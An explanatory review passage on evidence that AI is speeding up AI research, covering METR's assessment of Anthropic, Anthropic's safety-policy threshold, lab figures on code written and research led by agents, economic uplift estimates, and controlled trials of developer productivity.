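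On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same factor. The index shows no sign of the fourfold speed-up that would have resulted if the field had doubled its pace in 2024 and again in 2025. nostalgebraist questions crediting coding agents with Anthropic's speed-up, since OpenAI's similar one came before such agents were any good. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both, if Anthropic benefited from it later.

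The delay is a weakness in this explanation, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason at length, in February 2025, at least half a year before the break. Anthropic may have scaled up this kind of training only later, but that can't be confirmed from the public scores, which are also sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges.

The company-by-company results suggest anything from no new acceleration in AI as a whole to a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic's models are now improving faster than OpenAI's, and one of them holds the record, so the best score in the field should rise somewhat faster than before. The two record scores of the autumn are what one would expect if this faster rise had begun, but two models are too few to estimate a new rate.

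### What the unreleased models add

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out an explanation that released models alone would allow, in which Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was the same before and after it. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speedup factor from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

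Progress may have both jumped and sped up. In an informal exercise, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well. Whether there was a jump affects how much progress to expect later. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. A one-time jump of four points plus a new pace of 24.5 points a year gives 28.5 points in the first year, the same as a steady speedup by a factor of 1.9. In the second year, without another jump, the gain would be 24.5 points, compared with 28.5 under the steady speedup.

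In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the possibility that Mythos was a jump because it was much larger than earlier models. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested that it was about five times the size, and Anthropic could not keep increasing its training runs that quickly. Todd thought that greater size or chance was a more likely explanation than help from AI, and proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend.

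Later evidence has weakened both of Todd's favored explanations. The unreleased models make chance a less likely explanation, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth in compute has supported AI progress for years, but if compute keeps growing at its old rate, it can't explain why progress has sped up.

### Saturated tests and well-specified tasks

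Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR lists this among the weaknesses of its estimate. As on SWE-bench Verified, small errors near the ceiling have large effects. The assumption about task difficulty also matters most in this range, because it determines how much ability the last few percent require. Saturation can push the factor in either direction, and it adds uncertainty in the same range that provides the evidence for a recent speed-up.

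METR returned to the subject two weeks later with evidence from public models. In the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

An index built from well-specified tasks may also poorly reflect ordinary work. Todd guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks than the ECI, whose upper range depends more on mathematics. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons predicted from ECI scores with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's.

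A gap of that size is a good reason not to translate index points into hours of real work. A lower level of ability doesn't by itself mean slower progress, as METR's messier tasks showed, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, a doubled pace on benchmarks will mean a smaller change in what AI can do for its users.

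### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the 20% of the increase that is not due to AI is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Without AI, progress would run at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI makes it 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's overall judgment is a factor of about two, which gives 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's estimates. The lower factor of 1.4 gives 1.4 / 1.08 ≈ 1.3.

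The 80% figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic likewise said in the spring that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, and that it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. METR's account therefore requires AI to have become the main cause within about a year, as the original improvements lost their effect and the models became more useful.

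This is plausible, and some of the interviews support it. Brinsa reports one researcher's account that staff used to skip some experiments because programming a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI they now tested far more ideas. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

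METR also found that AI working alone could not yet contribute anything highly significant to the core of model training, although researchers saw early hints that this might soon change. The acceleration METR describes therefore comes mainly from people working with AI, which is well short of the strict definition of recursive self-improvement that Favaro and Clark use.

OpenAI's earlier speed-up is again the main problem for METR's explanation. The ECI kept rising at its new, faster rate for about two years after September 2024, so a change in training methods can have a lasting effect without AI doing much of the research. Attributing Anthropic's continued pace to AI requires evidence that this case is different. METR may have such evidence, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its view.

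### Judging a conclusion without the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. It cut estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that publication could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

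Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR's full case is stronger than its public one. METR is more cautious about the redacted material, much of which had several plausible interpretations, and says researchers at both organizations remain significantly uncertain. It also concedes that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

There are some reasons to trust that judgment. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Their judgment is more persuasive because the evidence changed their minds. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

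However, METR needs the labs' cooperation for its next assessment, and it notes that criticizing redactions could affect its access. Partway through the latest one, Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has reasons to prefer either a high or a low estimate, because a faster pace appeals to potential shareholders but also brings the company closer to a limit in its own safety policy.

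METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction. It would be too low if AI is closer to automating the research than it appears, and too high if other causes matter more than METR thinks or if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. Of these possibilities, the last best fits the company-by-company scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details of METR's bottleneck analysis are redacted.

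### Anthropic's threshold of a factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects improvement in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

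METR had already criticized Anthropic's handling of this risk in a May review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially well before automating all of it.

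Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, described the situation as of July 15 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less conviction this time, because its best task-based tests had saturated. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

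The private version that METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," Brinsa reports. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

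METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main assessment, agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement in August was defensible as a reading of the central estimate, but it presented a figure with a wide margin of error as if it were clearly on one side of a threshold.

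In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. That conclusion is reasonable given a factor of about two, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI began helping. If March 2024 to October 2025 was a slow period for Anthropic, METR's factor overstates the company's speedup by the policy's measure. METR also attributes less than a factor of two to AI, though the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling.

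On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended version of the filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The policy permits this because it counts expected progress as much as observed progress. The statement is therefore partly a forecast by people who know what the company is building, and outsiders can't check it until the next models come out.

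## The labs' own records of AI doing AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research and programming AI now does. These figures are the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up progress, because they describe the work itself and not just the finished models. But they are hard to check, since each company decides what to count and often uses its own models to count it.

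### Anthropic's figures in order of date

Most of the figures up to June 2026 come from the essay by Favaro and Clark. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of research work that Claude leads. The last two entries come from Infobae's October 2026 report on Anthropic's securities filing.

| Date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code |
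| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 made a test program for training AI run about 3 times faster |
| February 2026 | Claude led under 1% of research and development work |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview made the same test program run about 52 times faster |
| May 2026 | Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code |
| April–June 2026 | Engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 |
| August 2026 | Claude led 26% of research and development work |
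| July–September 2026 | Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024 |
| September 2026 | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions |

Merged code is code that has been added to a company's main codebase. Anthropic divides the merged lines it can trace to Claude by all merged lines. It calls the 80% figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes lines generated by other software. Anthropic's leaders had also given a figure of 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. If the filing's "contributions" cover more than merged lines, part of the rise between May and September comes from the change in definition.

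Anthropic calculates code per engineer by dividing the merged lines of code by the number of people who have written any code for the company in the previous twelve months. The result stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. If the filing uses the same method, output per engineer then rose more than fivefold in a single quarter.

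Together, the two sets of figures imply that the amount of code not written by Claude has also grown. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times the old amount of code, the other 20% was 1.6 times what an engineer produced in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of 45 times the old amount, the rest was 4.5 times what an engineer used to produce. People who now spend much of their time directing and reviewing Claude are very unlikely to be typing over four times as much code as before, so either Claude's true share is well above 90% or other software generated much of the remainder.

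Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Without Claude, Anthropic would have left most of those errors alone, so the fixes did not save it four years of labor.

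### A test program made 52 times faster

The figures of 3 and 52 come from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to shorten its running time as much as it can without breaking anything the tests cover. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

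A large increase in the speedup multiple can save little additional time. If the original program takes 100 minutes, making it 3 times faster saves 67 minutes. Making it 52 times faster saves only another 31, because just 33 minutes were left to cut. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and that it does not translate into faster training of real models.

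The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same code. It shows very fast improvement at a task with a fixed goal and a quick, reliable measurement. Agents also did best on large software projects under those conditions.

### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic has also tested Claude on work with less direction. In one project, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's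 production models.

A second test used real research sessions. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It rated the model's choice better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

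Those were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly at one decision in ten, the model would have the better idea about a quarter of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24%). Claude could therefore be useful as a second opinion long before it would make sense to let it direct the research.

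The broadest measure is the share of research and development that Claude "leads." According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data-processing system, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so that many trivial jobs do not outweigh a few large ones. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

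The share of research and development work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the definition of leading makes sudden jumps likely. A model that improves from doing 45% of a typical task to doing 55% may go from leading almost nothing to leading a great deal. Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May, but three months later it led only about a quarter of the research and development work.

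### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

In its report of September 6, 2026, OpenAI counts every eight hours of coding agent runtime as one agent-workday. Before June 2026, the agents ran for less total time than the people in its research organization worked. By mid-August, OpenAI recorded 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In its second report, of November 18, it put daily runtime at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

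This total counts eight hours an agent spends on a failed approach the same as eight hours spent on a successful experiment. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that the extra runtime produces a proportional amount of research. Individual use also varies widely around the average. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a few researchers comfortably used many agents while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. That seems to have changed quickly, because in the November figures more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more agents running at once.

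Spending on agents has risen rapidly too. OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers. For the median researcher, this came to over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures fit Epoch AI's finding in *Leading AI companies* that spending was doubling roughly every month. But switching to a more expensive model raises the figure even if the researcher gets no more work done, and OpenAI says such switches are part of the increase.

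Agents also now provide some of the help researchers used to get from colleagues. OpenAI saw fewer requests in one of its main internal technical support channels and found no sign that the requests had moved to another human-run channel. This is better evidence than runtime that agents do useful work, because people stop asking colleagues for help only if they can get it elsewhere or no longer need it.

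### Success on the tasks that researchers delegate

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers decide which tasks to delegate, so these percentages depend on their choices as well as on the agents' ability. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. The overall success rate is then 24% if a fifth of the delegated tasks are easy, and 45% if half are. A change in what researchers delegate could produce nearly the whole rise from 23% to 46% even if the agents did not improve.

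Researchers may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which lowers the success rate and can hide improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the entire rise. But tasks that take people equally long can still differ in difficulty, and OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in ability.

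The two groups also give a rough time horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks. Fitting METR's curve to the groups' midpoints gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. A curve fitted to two points is very uncertain, but two hours is far below the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. This is further evidence that horizons on tidy test tasks overstate what agents can do in ordinary research.

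The success rate also depends heavily on the type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the 75% includes tasks that agents completed after a person stepped in. OpenAI found in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed a person to intervene at least once.

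Anthropic reports much higher success rates than OpenAI, but the two companies' percentages are not comparable. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, OpenAI sorts them by length, and in each company an AI system judges the results by that company's own criteria. On Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one such task, Claude took about two hours to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would usually take two or three days.

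OpenAI's interviews describe where the ideas for new models came from, which can't be learned from any of the counts. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in the autumn, they said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop." If the account of GPT-6.2 Astra is right, AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as labor to its successors, which matters more for recursive self-improvement than another increase in runtime. But the account relies on the recollections of a few insiders, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much those insights improved the model.

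### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Research also includes choosing problems, reading results, discussing them and waiting for experiments to finish. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only one part of a job. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

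Suppose a ten-day project consists of five days of coding and five days of other work. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes 0.625 days instead of five. The whole project then takes 5.625 days, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other five days would remain, so the project could never go more than twice as fast.

| Share of the work that is coding | Coding 8 times faster | Coding 45 times faster | Coding takes no time |
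|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 2.91 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

When half the work is coding, speeding up the coding 45 times instead of 8 times makes the whole project only another 10% faster. The share of the work that AI can speed up matters far more, and that share is growing. Agents now do work other than writing code, such as monitoring training runs and helping researchers with technical problems. AI may also relieve the bottleneck in code review at Anthropic. The company calculates that if Claude had automatically reviewed every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Other limits are harder to remove. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

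The law also assumes that each project needs the same amount of code as before, which can't be true at Anthropic. If half the work was coding and every project still needed the same amount of code, code per person could at most have doubled, but the company reported an eightfold increase. Its staff must be using more code for each piece of research, writing longer code for the same purpose, or writing code that has little to do with research.

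### Thomas Kwa's estimate

Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, has tried to estimate the "researcher uplift" that the eightfold increase implies. An uplift of 2 means AI is as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything they do. The calculation is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

It starts from a standard economic model in which research depends on code and on all other work:

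research = code^*α* × other work^(1 − *α*).

Here *α* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the answers colleagues considered reasonable. In this model, more code always increases research, but each addition helps less than the one before. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research rises by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

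This model assumes a particular answer to the question of how well extra code can replace other work. Kwa therefore tries a more general version, which uses a number *σ* for how easily one can replace the other. A low *σ* means that code is of little use without more of everything else, as a left shoe is without a right one. If coding becomes *s* times faster and researchers divide their time in the best way, then with *α* = ½ the uplift *U* and the increase in code *M* are

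*U* = (½ *s*^(*σ* − 1) + ½)^(1/(*σ* − 1)) and *M* = *s*^*σ* · *U*^(1 − *σ*).

Setting *σ* = 1 gives the simpler model. The table shows the coding speed and uplift that follow from an eightfold increase and from the later 45-fold increase.

| How well code replaces other work | Coding speed if *M* = 8 | Uplift if *M* = 8 | Coding speed if *M* = 45 | Uplift if *M* = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (*σ* = 0.5) | 23× | 2.7 | 550× | 3.7 |
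| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | 8× | 2.8 | 45× | 6.7 |
| Well (*σ* = 2) | 4.8× | 2.9 | 23× | 12.2 |

With an eightfold increase in code, the uplift is nearly the same in all three cases. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers should shift most of their time away from coding. They can then produce eight times the code only if coding has become 23 times faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code replaces other work well, they should spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup would explain the increase.

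Kwa is confident mainly because of this stability, but it holds only for increases of around eightfold. At 45-fold, the same equations give values from 3.7 to 12.2, so we can infer less about research from the newer figure, even though it is larger.

Even if output has risen eightfold, AI may be writing more lines to do the same thing. In a METR experiment, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 2.1. Kwa replies that Claude already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and that later models are not much wordier. Longer code therefore can't explain most of the rise from 2.5 to 8.

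The objection that much of the code has little value is harder to answer. When code is easy to produce, people are tempted to build tools they would never have written by hand, and some of Anthropic's code goes into commercial products that don't advance its research. The model allows for extra code being worth less, but it assumes that researchers spend their time in whatever way most helps research. They may instead write more code because it has become more enjoyable, or because colleagues notice it. One of Kwa's colleagues thought that useful code might really have increased about 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 in the simple model.

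After allowing for these problems, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone provide an uplift of about 2.5, and probably above 2. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace is proportional to researchers' speed to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.5 would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

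The 45-fold figure is a useful test of the method. Even its lowest uplift, 3.7, would make progress about twice as fast, while METR's October assessment implies a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 for AI's contribution. Delay could explain part of the difference, because code written in the summer may not improve a model until months later. More likely, much of the additional code adds little to research. If so, the eightfold figure probably includes some of the same kind of code, which would make Kwa's estimate somewhat too high.

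### What the staff surveys can show

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Greenblatt's formula gives another reason to doubt the figure, because it implies that a fourfold increase would have made the company's progress more than twice as fast, and Anthropic denied in April that this had happened.

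The survey in Anthropic's February risk report had a small sample and a miscounted answer. In May, METR also objected to the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It recommended a larger survey with finer options, along with other evidence that could give earlier warning.

METR said that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6, persuaded it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the survey itself, so outsiders had only the company's summary.

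OpenAI asked a better question in its survey of 101 people, because they had to weigh AI against headcount. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the best coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, and 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). If each additional member adds less to a larger team, the implied figure is lower.

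OpenAI's figure of 1.7 is far below Anthropic's fourfold estimate, although OpenAI asked its question later, about stronger models. It would be an underestimate if people were reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically, or assumed they would still have older agents, and both may be true. The gap still shows that these estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### Other labs and outside checks

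The evidence on Google DeepMind and xAI is much less detailed. The internal Google data that Naam used measure the length of tasks AI can finish, not the share of research it does, and Musk gave no measurement with his remark about Grok's development. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI can't establish how far AI has taken over research at the other two labs.

Both companies that publish figures want more disclosure. OpenAI has proposed that AI labs publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to monitor key measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. Evaluators with that access could rate a sample of the tasks themselves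 and compare their ratings with Claude's.

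## Experiments and field studies with software developers

Labs that survey their staff about AI ask them to guess how fast they would have worked without it. Researchers outside the labs have measured AI's effect on productivity more directly. Some randomly assign which tasks a developer may use AI for, and others compare developers' output before and after they started using it. In early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down. By early 2026, the larger studies found that developers produced more code with AI, but the increase in finished software was smaller.

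### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. These were mature projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each one, whether AI was allowed. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, developers could not appear more productive by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

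When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

and adjusted it for how long the developers had expected each task to take. Over 246 tasks, *S* was +19%, so the work took longer with AI. Without the adjustment the figure would have been 34%, because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

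The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were fairly good at estimating how long individual tasks would take, with forecasts that correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

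Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and developers complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could have sped up work substantially on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial tested models with time horizons of an hour or less, so it is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

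### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR published the results in February 2026, along with reasons to distrust them (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
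| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw data do not rule out that AI made no difference. But the data probably understate AI's benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

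Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three, an average saving of 28%. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 10%.

Other developers declined to take part, and those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some participants often left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Recorded times also became less reliable because developers worked on other things while an agent was running.

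METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them would refuse. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't select.

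### Felt gains and measured gains

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal because nobody has to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard may save days compared with building it by hand, but gains little if the project did not need one.

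Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, but METR's first trial, which involved different people, was measuring a slowdown at that time. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusual.

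The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared perceived and measured gains on the same measure for the same people. The gap was about 40 percentage points, but it comes from 16 developers using early tools, so it can't simply be subtracted from the gains reported in later surveys. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains by counting time saved on tasks they would not have done without AI. It advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to put the question to managers.

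### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

At the time of the 2025 trial, the best models could already solve around half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In a March note, METR (2026) offers a partial explanation of how such models could still slow developers down. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The main analysis covers the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

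The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and would have merged 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's result by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem. More of Claude 4 Opus's patches passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of the additional passing patches were of poor quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in quality.

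The agents had a single attempt and couldn't revise their work in response to the maintainer's comments, as a human contributor would. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce mergeable work, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the rejection rate is probably out of date.

Scores based on the maintainers' decisions also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at release. The review is strong evidence that test scores overstated how useful these models were, but very weak evidence that they overstated how fast the models were improving.

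### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

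To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then divided out the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If a developer's output rises by 50% after they adopt AI and those coworkers' output rises by 20%, the estimated gain from AI is 25% (1.5/1.2 = 1.25).

The main estimate is a 46% gain in output at April 2026 levels of AI use. Only about 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The remaining increase in the company's output reached everyone at once, so the study can't show whether it came from AI, for example from automated reviewers. AI's total effect on the company's output is therefore a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09.

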